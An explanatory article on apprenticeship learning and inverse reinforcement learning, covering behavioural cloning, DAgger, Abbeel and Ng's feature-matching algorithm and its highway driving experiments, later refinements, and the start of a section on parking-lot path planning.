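# Apprenticeship learning in robotics and games: learning rewards from expert demonstrations for driving, helicopter flight, videogames and table tennis

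## Learning what an expert wants instead of writing a reward by hand

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert. In the best-known form, the program first infers a reward function, a numerical score that rates the expert's behaviour highly, and then searches for behaviour of its own that scores well. Researchers have tried this or similar methods on simulated highways, parking lots, public roads, aerobatic helicopters, videogames and table tennis. The method grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program finds good behaviour by trial and error or by planning. In reinforcement learning an engineer normally writes the reward function in advance, but for many everyday skills nobody knows how to write one.

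### A car behind a truck

Suppose a car in the middle lane of a highway is closing on a slow truck. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the car's lane and speed and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking or moving left. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, such as how far away the truck will be after a second of braking. The *reward function* scores each state or action, and the learner tries to maximize the total score. Control engineers often reverse the sign and call the result a *cost function*, which a planner tries to minimize.

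Rewards that come later usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts about 37 percent as much as a collision now. The states, actions, dynamics, discount factor, reward and probabilities of starting in each state make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Once all of these are fixed, finding the best policy only takes computation, though sometimes a great deal of it.

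The reward is the awkward ingredient. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. Each of these can become a *feature*, a measured property of the state. The reward is then a weighted sum,

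R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each φ is a feature and each w is the *weight* that says how much it counts. The discounted total of each feature that a policy accumulates on average is the policy's *feature expectations*; multiply these by the weights, add them up, and the result is the policy's expected score.

Weighting the features is harder than listing them. Suppose the reward subtracts 0.2 points for each second below the desired speed and 1 point for a lane change. Ignoring discounting, the car should overtake if the truck would delay it by more than five seconds. If a lane change loses 10 points instead, the car will sit behind the truck for up to fifty seconds. Neither penalty looks absurd, and the passengers' comfort and the risk of a crash need weights on the same scale. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not think they could confidently specify a reward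 for driving well. They add that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a program would still have to compute it from lane positions. They write that in practice engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

A hand-written reward can also go wrong in ways its author did not foresee. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

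People can drive without being able to write a reward for driving, and an engineer can record them. The recording, called a *demonstration*, is a sequence of states, often along with the actions taken. The engineer can use it to train a program that copies the actions, build a controller that follows the recorded path, or infer the reward.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. The input is the state, the label is the expert's action, and no reward is used. The standard early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered the Navlab, a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives the usual account, in which Dean Pomerleau drove the van, collected camera images with the matching steering angles, and trained the network on the pairs.

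The later version of ALVINN learned from human driving, but the first learned only from simulated roads. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the network on 1,200 road images, each labelled with the turn that would bring the vehicle back to the road centre about seven metres ahead. The image generator could supply these labels because it had drawn the road. The network had 1,217 inputs, from a coarse camera image, a laser range finder and one unit for road brightness. It steered a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus in sunny autumn weather. Another group there had driven the same course twice as fast with a conventional image-processing program. The network's advantage was that it took half an hour to train, while the conventional programs had taken months to develop and tune.

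Pomerleau first used a human driver in a scheme he called training "on-the-fly". He presented it at a conference in 1990, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, and described it again in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the current image and steering direction. The network could then drive that road, including stretches it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

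A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of returning there after drifting off. Pomerleau had already warned in 1989 that training on accurate driving alone would not be enough. To supply the missing examples, software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the steering label for each shift, so that one real image became fifteen examples. ALVINN therefore learned to recover from Pomerleau's geometric corrections rather than from the driver's demonstrations.

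### How small errors compound

The missing recoveries are an example of a general weakness of cloning. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples, but a policy's own actions determine which states come next. If the car steers slightly wrong, it reaches a view of the road that is rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

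*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the extra loss caused by a clone's mistakes. Let e be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits, and let the task last T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the clone would make about eT of them. But a mistake at any step can spoil all the steps that follow, so the extra loss can reach the order of eT². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT is 1 and eT² is 100.

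The upper bound of 100 is uninformative here, because the total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway. Being right 99 percent of the time on the expert's states therefore does not, by itself, guarantee anything about a clone's total loss. The actual loss depends on the task. In a sequence-prediction example due to Kääriäinen, one error makes every later answer wrong until a second error cancels it, and the expected number of mistakes for the same e and T is about 29, far below 100 but far above 1. A better proof cannot remove the square in general, because in some problems the extra loss does grow with T².

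### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

More recordings of good driving do little to help, since they show the same good states again. What the learner lacks is the expert's advice about the bad states that the learner itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect it, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2011 under the name DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. It runs as follows:

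1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let that policy act, and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

In an optional variant, the expert takes control for a fraction of the early steps so that a bad first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states.

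The guarantee improves from eT² to roughly ueT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An expert driver can quickly correct a car that is half a metre off centre, so u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. Where the expert cannot recover from a wrong action, as at the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. The error rate e is now the error of the best single policy on the states that the successive learners visited, and a simple policy may be unable to fit such a varied collection. As Bagnell states the result, either the supervised problem becomes too hard or at least one of the policies trained along the way imitates the teacher well.

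Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two videogames. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human expert supplied the steering on a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The learner computed its steering as a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data, and Bagnell says the kart still fell off three to four times per lap. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples per round, the kart no longer fell off.

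In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of standing right next to one. DAgger gathered such examples and reached an average distance of about 3,000 on stages some 4,200 to 4,300 long. That beat every other method in the comparison but left many stages unfinished. Bagnell also reports a later test in which a small aircraft trained this way flew between trees in dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. It typically failed by dodging one tree, losing it from the camera's narrow view, and hitting it sideways while avoiding the next.

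DAgger needs an expert to be available in every round, and the half-trained policy has to act so that its mistakes can be corrected. Those mistakes are harmless in a racing game but can be dangerous in a real vehicle. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) fairly describes DAgger as behavioural cloning with a data-collection loop added. It still learns a mapping from states to actions, without learning what the actions are for.

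### Following the recorded path

A second way to use a demonstration is to keep the expert's path but discard the expert's commands. The recorded path through states over time becomes a *target trajectory*, and a controller computes its own commands to stay close to it.

In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) worked with a human-like robot arm and a pendulum. Davies (2000) summarizes the task as swinging a weight on a stick up from below the hand and balancing it above. A vision system tracked features of a person's demonstration that the experimenters had chosen, such as the angle of the pendulum. Atkeson and Schaal stress in a companion paper that the robot had only one human demonstration. Replaying the person's motion did not work, so the robot built a model of the task from repeated attempts, and a planner used the model to compute a movement suited to the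 arm.

According to the abstract of *Robot Learning From Demonstration*, the robot "learns a reward function" from the demonstration, which sounds like the third approach. Abbeel and Ng describe the reward more narrowly, as a penalty on the squared deviation from the demonstrated trajectory. By that description, the researchers chose the form of the reward in advance and the demonstration supplied the path. This works for a pendulum, which behaves the same way every time, but Abbeel and Ng point out that it fails on a highway, where traffic differs on every drive and a path that was clear before may be blocked. Bagnell makes the same criticism of trajectory learning in general and includes the helicopter aerobatics among the examples, but notes that the boundary is blurred, because a library of trajectories can cover a wide range of new situations if they are selected and blended well.

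### Inferring the reward

In 1998, Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell had in mind not only robots but also computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify directly.

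Control theorists studied this problem earlier, under the name "inverse optimal control". Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) date it to Kalman in 1964, who solved it for systems with a single input. Bagnell prefers this name to "inverse reinforcement learning", arguing that reinforcement learning treats the dynamics as unknown, whereas most of the inverse methods take them as given.

Ng and Russell published the first solutions for Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Jordan Alexander sets out their central result in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018. Suppose there are finitely many states, and number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is a₁. List the rewards of all the states in a vector R, and let P₁ and Pₐ be the tables of transition probabilities under a₁ and under some other action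 a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the expert's policy continues from there. The condition therefore holds when no single departure from the expert's action leads, on average, to better states. Because the condition is linear in R, linear programming can find a reward that satisfies it. Many rewards do, including a reward of zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added preferences that the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin and that the rewards be small and mostly zero. For the more realistic case where only some recorded trajectories are available, they represented the reward as a weighted sum of features and alternated between adjusting the weights and computing the best policy for them. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm builds on this scheme, but is designed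 to match the expert's performance without necessarily recovering the expert's true reward.

Researchers learn rewards in the hope that a reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase from Ng and Russell that Abbeel and Ng repeat. A highway driving policy must specify an action for every arrangement of traffic, while the reward may need only half a dozen weights. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable and leave the reward intact. For example, a policy copied from an expert driving on dry roads brakes too late in the rain. The weights on speed and collisions need not change, and a planner that uses them with a model of wet-road dynamics will brake earlier.

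According to Abbeel and Ng, reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it depends on the features chosen for the reward. Weights fitted to highway driving don't account for pedestrians unless someone has included a feature for them.

Inferring a reward also takes a lot of computation, because the usual algorithms must find the best behaviour under each candidate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that this replaces the relatively easy problem of imitating an expert with a hard problem that must be solved many times. It proposes reducing the computation by also using the demonstrations to guide the search towards states where a good policy spends its time, much as a few waypoints along the shortest route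 shorten the search through a maze.

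## The 2004 algorithm and its highway driving simulator

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 aims only to score about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward. It assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the engineers have listed. A learner that accumulates as much of every feature as the expert does therefore earns the same score, whatever the weights are.

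### Matching feature expectations

In compact form, the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and the feature expectations of a policy π are

µ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where E is the average over many runs, and the policy's expected score is w·µ(π). Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1. They also require the absolute values of the true weights, w*, to add up to at most 1, so the reward in any state lies between −1 and 1. A feature that is always fully present has an expectation of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

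The program estimates the expert's feature expectations, µE, by adding up the discounted features along each recording and averaging over the recordings. It uses only the states, not the expert's actions. The algorithm receives one number per feature, however long the drive.

Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Under the true weights, their scores differ by

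|w*·µ(π) − w*·µE| = |w*·(µ(π) − µE)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖µ(π) − µE‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖ ‖ means ordinary straight-line length. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. The second holds because the length of w* is never more than the sum of its absolute values, which is at most 1. The argument works for every permitted w*, so the learner does not need to know which one is the expert's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, still introduces apprenticeship learning through this bound.

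Two policies can have the same feature expectations and still behave differently. Ignoring discounting, an expert who splits every drive equally between the left and right lanes has the same lane totals, on average, as a learner that tosses a coin before each drive to pick a lane and stays in it. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many policies can satisfy the matching condition, and maximum entropy methods add a rule for choosing among them.

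The bound also assumes that the features cover everything the expert cares about. Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s) plus a remainder of size at most r in each state. Over a whole run, the remainder can raise or lower the expert's and the learner's scores by up to r/(1 − γ) each, so the learner can fall short by up to a further 2r/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation and say only that the loss is proportional to the largest remainder. Syed and Schapire (2007) give the factor of 2/(1 − γ) in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. With γ = 0.9 and a highest possible score of 10, a remainder of 0.05 per step can add a full point to the learner's shortfall.

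None of the features in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment measures lane changes, although drivers try not to make too many. A learned policy could therefore change lanes constantly and still spend the same share of its time in each lane as the expert.

### The loop

The program finds a matching policy by repeating two computations, one for the weights and one for the policy:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
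2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection along with its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning, and step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning or planning. Step 2 limits the length of the weight vector because doubling all the weights would otherwise double the margin. If each policy is drawn as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the best weight vector is perpendicular to the plane that separates the expert's point from all the others by the widest gap. Support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, solve the same problem, so an existing solver can handle step 2. Abbeel and Ng call this the max-margin version of the algorithm.

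The loop makes progress because the solver in step 4 could have chosen the expert's own policy. The policy it chooses therefore scores at least as well as the expert's under the current weights, whereas every earlier policy scored worse. As a result, some blend of the old and new policies comes closer to the expert than the old ones did.

A blend here is a *mixed policy*. At the start of each run, the program picks one policy from the collection with fixed probabilities and follows it to the end. The feature expectations of the mixed policy are the average of those of its components, weighted by those probabilities.

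The *projection version* is simpler. It keeps one running point in place of the whole collection.

The program finds this point with a short formula, so it doesn't need the quadratic solver from step 2. The next weights are the vector from the running point to µE. After finding the best policy for those weights, the program takes the line from the running point to the new policy's point and moves the running point to the place on that line closest to µE.

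### One projection step in numbers

Take two features and an expert with µE = (3, 1). The starting policy has µ(0) = (1, 2), too little of the first feature and too much of the second. The arrow to the expert gives the first weights:

w(1) = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), with length √5 ≈ 2.24.

Suppose the best policy for these weights has µ(1) = (4, 0). It scores 8, against 5 for the expert and 0 for the starting policy, and it overshoots the expert on both features. The line from (1, 2) to (4, 0) runs in the direction (3, −2). The fraction of the way along it that comes closest to the expert is

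α = (3, −2)·(2, −1) / (3, −2)·(3, −2) = 8/13 ≈ 0.62.

The running point moves to (1, 2) + (8/13)(3, −2) ≈ (2.85, 0.77), and its distance from the expert falls from 2.24 to 0.28. To match this point, the program follows policy 0 in about 38 percent of runs and policy 1 in about 62 percent.

With ε = 0.3 the loop can stop here. If the expert's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the expert scores 2.00 and the mixture 1.81, a loss of 0.19. With a smaller ε the loop continues, and the next weights are (3, 1) − (2.85, 0.77) ≈ (0.15, 0.23). The second feature's weight, which was −1 in the previous round, is now positive and larger than the first feature's. Weights from a single round show how the learner's current behaviour must change to resemble the expert's, but they can be a poor guide to what the expert wants.

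The max-margin and projection versions give the same mixture when there are only two policies. From the third policy on, their results can differ, because max-margin finds the nearest mixture of all the policies, while projection mixes only the newest policy with the running point.

### Choosing a policy at the end

The max-margin loop produces a collection of policies. For any permitted reward, at least one of them scores no more than ε below the expert, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person try the policies and pick an acceptable one. With a small extension to the method, the person has to examine at most k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features.

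The alternative is to use the mixed policy nearest to µE. This needs no human judgement, but the driving can be cautious on one trip and reckless on the next. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed how to turn any mixed policy into a single policy with the same expected score. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in proportion to the discounted number of times the mixture would have taken it there. In the example above, suppose the car is behind a truck twice per run on average under policy 0, which brakes each time, and once under policy 1, which overtakes. Braking then has a weight of 2 × 5/13 and overtaking 1 × 8/13, so the combined policy brakes with probability 10/18, or 56 percent.

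### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems. By the first, both versions of the loop stop after a number of iterations of order at most

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The second theorem covers the error from estimating µE. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's score is no more than ε below the expert's if the number of recordings, m, satisfies

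m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

For k = 15, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000 and the logarithm is log 600 ≈ 6.4, which gives about 19,000 recordings. The guarantee is still fairly loose, since an error of 1 is a tenth of the highest possible score. Halving the allowed error would quadruple the number of recordings. In the driving experiment, which had 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute recording.

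The theorem gives a number of recordings that is enough for any expert in any environment, so one recording may well be enough for a driver whose behaviour hardly varies. The proof bounds the chance that the average of any one feature is badly off and adds up these chances over all the features, without assuming anything about how steady the expert is. Still, the theorem does not guarantee the driving results, so the experiment is the only evidence for them. The bound on iterations is similarly pessimistic. With the same k, γ and ε and an exactly known µE, the formula in the proof gives an upper limit of about 11,000 iterations, while Abbeel and Ng ran 30.

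The bound in the second theorem also rises with the number of features. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every combination of state and action could represent any reward. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, this would take 65,536 features, and the bound for the same relative error would rise to about 194 million recordings. A short list of features needs less data because the engineers have already decided what can affect the reward.

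Later analysis tightened the bound in the first theorem. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised the projection version as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a function over a convex region. Here the region contains the feature expectations of every mixed policy. Listing its corners is impractical, since a problem with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, but finding the furthest corner in a given direction only requires finding the best policy under given weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) gives the resulting tighter bound, which removes the logarithm.

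Zahavy and colleagues also propose a faster variant that can take "away steps", which directly reduce the probability of bad early policies. The original algorithm reduces their probability only by adding new policies. The number of iterations the variant needs grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε².

### Comparison with copying on a grid

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid. The agent tried to move in one of four directions, but 30 percent of the time it made a random move instead. The grid had 64 square regions, each with one feature and a 10 percent chance of a positive reward. The expert was the optimal policy. Over 30 iterations, the two versions of the loop converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead.

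They then varied the number of recordings and compared the feature-matching algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used one rule for each region, either always taking the expert's most common action there or choosing each action as often as the expert had. The algorithm came close to the expert's score after a few recordings, far fewer than the copying methods needed. With few recordings, the two region-based methods did better than cell-by-cell copying, but they never reached the expert's level because one rule per region is too crude. The algorithm needed even fewer recordings when it knew in advance which regions carried rewards.

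The comparison favours feature matching in several ways. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features supplied, and the algorithm had a complete model of the grid and an exact solver, which the copying methods did not use. The reported score was that of the best policy in the collection, which no one could identify with certainty without knowing the true reward. Cell-by-cell copying is also a weak baseline, since it learns nothing about a cell from its neighbours. Still, the experiment shows how much a known model and a short list of relevant features can reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

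### Five driving styles

For the second test, Abbeel and Ng wrote a simulator of a three-lane highway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic, and cannot brake. It has five actions: steer to one of the three lanes, or drive off the road along the left or right verge, which is sometimes necessary to avoid a collision.

Five of the 15 features indicate which lane or verge the car is on. The other ten indicate the distance to the closest car in the same lane, from −7 to +2 car lengths, where 0 is a collision. One of the authors drove in each of five styles for two minutes, giving 1,200 samples per style at ten samples per second. The program ran for 30 iterations and solved a simplified, discretized version of the driving problem in each. A person then chose a policy by inspection.

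The "nice" driver's first priority is avoiding collisions, and it then prefers the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and the verge, in that order. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane and swerves onto the verge to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drives on the verge and returns to the road to hit them. The "middle lane" driver stays in the middle and ignores other cars. The percentages below are shares of driving time.

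| Style | Collisions, human | Collisions, learned | Collision weight | Most-used position, human | Same position, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | Right lane, 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 | Right lane, 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 | Right lane, 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 | Right verge, 70.6% | 73.3% |
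| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 | Middle lane, 100% | 100% |

Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm reproduced every driving style qualitatively. They could not measure success by the true reward, because nobody had written one down. The algorithm does not distinguish harmful aims from good ones, as the nasty driving style shows most plainly. Its collision weight was +0.234, the largest weight reported for that style, and the learned policy spent more time in collisions than its teacher had.

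The nice policy's human teacher never hit a car, but the learned policy has a collision value of 0.0001, or roughly one tenth-of-a-second sample in every 17 minutes of driving. This difference in feature expectations is tiny, but it could be serious on a road. The algorithm's stopping rule gives every feature the same weight when it measures distance, so an error of 0.0001 in collisions counts the same as an equal error in the use of the left lane.

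The weights mostly match the instructions, though Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The nice driver's weights penalise collisions and driving on either verge, and favour the right lane. But the weights for the middle lane (0.0078) and the left lane (0.0077) are nearly equal, although the driver meant to prefer the middle. For the middle lane driver, who was indifferent to collisions, the collision weight is close to zero and the middle lane weight is 0.81.

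The human figures for the two right-lane styles are identical to four decimal places, except that the values for the right lane and the right verge are swapped. Two separate two-minute drives would be unlikely to produce this, so one row may contain a copying error.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) still describes the highway results as promising, but names the ambiguity of the reward as the method's main problem. It also matters for judging the results that the human driver supplied 15 averages for each style, while the engineers supplied the features, the simulator, the solver and the final choice of policy.

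### Harder features and missing failures

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm performed poorly in a later highway test. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) compared several methods on a highway with police cars, several speeds and many irrelevant features. On the "lawful" driving style, the algorithm's policy differed from the expert's choices 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.7 percent for a random policy. Its feature expectations were 0.202 away from the expert's, barely closer than the random policy's 0.220. Its average speed was 1.05, while the expert's was 2.41. Levine and colleagues' proposed method, which builds its own combinations of features, reached a distance of 0.025.

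The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but a related linear method also did poorly in it, which Levine and colleagues blame on the irrelevant features. A weighted sum also cannot represent some rewards. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the same researchers built a grid world where being near an object of one colour is bad unless an object of a second colour is also near, in which case it is good. No pair of separate weights on the two distances can express this. In the researchers' experiments, the projection algorithm and Syed and Schapire's method both did worse than the three methods they chose to report in the main text.

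More demonstrations do not help if they all leave out the same thing. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, used an 8-by-8 grid with some unsafe cells, where a fifth of moves do not go as intended. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps 24.6 percent of the time. They gave the algorithm 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal safely, and the learned policy entered unsafe cells 82.6 percent of the time. The learned reward was high at the goal but did not distinguish the unsafe cells from their neighbours.

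An expert who fails a quarter of the time would not produce 10,000 safe runs by chance, so these recordings were not the random sample that the second theorem requires. Zhou and Li observe that people tend to demonstrate successes. Their remedy adds a model checker, a program that computes the probability that the policy reaches an unsafe cell. If the probability is above a set limit, the checker returns examples of failing paths, and the loop chooses weights that steer the policy away from them. With a limit of 5 percent, the learned policy entered unsafe cells 4.2 percent of the time. The engineers supplied the safety requirement, so they had to know which cells were unsafe.

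### Doing better than the expert

The bound on the learner's score works in both directions. A policy that matches the expert does almost as well as the expert and, as Syed and Schapire point out, almost as badly. Their 2007 version can do better if the engineers know the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of a feature is good or bad. They define every feature so that more is better, which makes all the weights zero or positive, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The goal is then the mixed policy ψ that achieves

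max over ψ, min over w, of [w·µ(ψ) − w·µE].

This is a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the weights under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. Suppose the expert again has (3, 1) and some policy achieves (3.5, 1.2). The least favourable weights put everything on the second feature, and the policy still scores 0.2 higher than the expert, so it beats the expert under every permitted reward. The largest worst-case advantage a policy can achieve is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert's.

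Their algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights of features on which that policy did well relative to the expert, raises the others, and repeats. The final policy is an equal mixture of all the policies found. The number of iterations grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's original bound.

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection algorithm on a simulated highway with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A "fast" expert drove at top speed, ignored collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. The projection algorithm copied both the speed and the collision rate, while the new algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. A "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied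 this behavior too, but the new algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

The algorithm can also run without an expert if µE is set to zero. It then drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road, exactly as it had after learning from the bad expert. This good driving came from the signs that the engineers had built into the features. Learning from the fast expert led to more collisions than using no expert, because the algorithm gave up some safety to match the expert's speed.

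Fixing the signs also prevents the algorithm from learning the nasty style, since the features already define collisions as bad. Syed and Schapire advise engineers who are unsure of a sign to include both the feature and its negative. If engineers do this for every feature, the algorithm loses any possible advantage over the expert and goes back to imitation.

In 2008, Syed and colleagues solved the same problem as a single linear program. On a 128-by-128 grid, the program reached 95 percent of the expert's score in 80 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest version of the game algorithm. The two algorithms have the same guarantee, but the linear program improved less on flawed experts. When the expert was a fast but careless driver and the true weights were drawn at random, the expert averaged 8.25, the linear program 8.84 and the game algorithm 9.83.

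### Replacing the exact solver

All of these methods must find the best policy for given weights, and exact solvers become impractical when there are many states. A later version for parking lots uses a path planner instead. Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, kept the projection method but replaced the solver with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future score of each action. Their simulated car had 13 distance sensors with 16 possible readings each, giving 2⁵² combinations, too many to list in a table. Each reading of each sensor was a separate feature, 208 in all, so a weighted sum could still reward a sensor's middle distances more than its extremes.

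The program learned from 90 demonstrations and reached what Sharifzadeh and colleagues call satisfactory results in six iterations of the loop, each with 3,000 training steps for the network. The car avoided walls and other cars in every test scenario, on a three-lane highway with at most two cars ahead. For one side sensor, the program gave the highest weight to the shortest distance, because the human driver had liked to drive next to the wall.

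The original argument for progress depends on a solver that can do at least as well as the expert, but a neural network may fail to find the best policy. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the learned reward as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner. He gives the example of a videogame in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. Collecting a star then identifies the player as the human, so the learned reward may come to consist of little else. A learner trained on that reward tries to collect stars, fails, and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

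In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy is trained to make the network classify its behaviour as the expert's. Engineers no longer need to list features for a weighted sum. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), this produced more realistic lane keeping and car following than behavioural cloning on recorded highway traffic, particularly over long stretches, where a clone's errors compound. The basic method matches the expert's states and actions without recovering an explicit reward, but a variant called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning does recover one.

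## Parking lot driving

The 2004 highway program computed an action for every state of a small, simplified road. In a parking lot, a robotic car usually uses a planner to compute a single path from its position to its goal, and a controller to steer along it. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total penalty, so someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a sharp turn compared with ten metres of reversing. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) inferred these trade-offs from a human driver. They still matched the expert's feature totals, but replaced the policy with a path and the exact solver with a path planner.

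### The costs of a path

Like the reward in the 2004 algorithm, the cost of a path is a weighted sum. In a summary with the same title as the study, van Laarhoven (2009) lists its seven terms:

- the distance driven forward
- the distance driven in reverse
- the number of switches between forward and reverse
- the distance driven off the road
- how far the car is from the nearest lane, added up along the path
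- how badly the car's heading is out of line with that lane
- how sharply the path bends

The lane terms need a map of the lanes, which the engineers had to draw by hand. The heading term is sin²(2(θ − α)), where θ is the car's heading and α is the lane's. It is zero when the car is parallel or perpendicular to the lane, and largest at 45 degrees.

The planner also penalizes collisions and turns tighter than the car can make. Abbeel and colleagues set these two weights by hand, at very large values, instead of learning them from demonstrations. A driver who never hits anything shows that a collision is worse than the detours taken to avoid one, but not how much worse. In the 2004 experiment, where the collision weight was learned, even the "nice" policy occasionally collided. With a very large fixed weight, the planner avoids collisions whenever it can find a path without one, and the demonstrations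 only affect the choice among the remaining paths.

### Search, then smoothing

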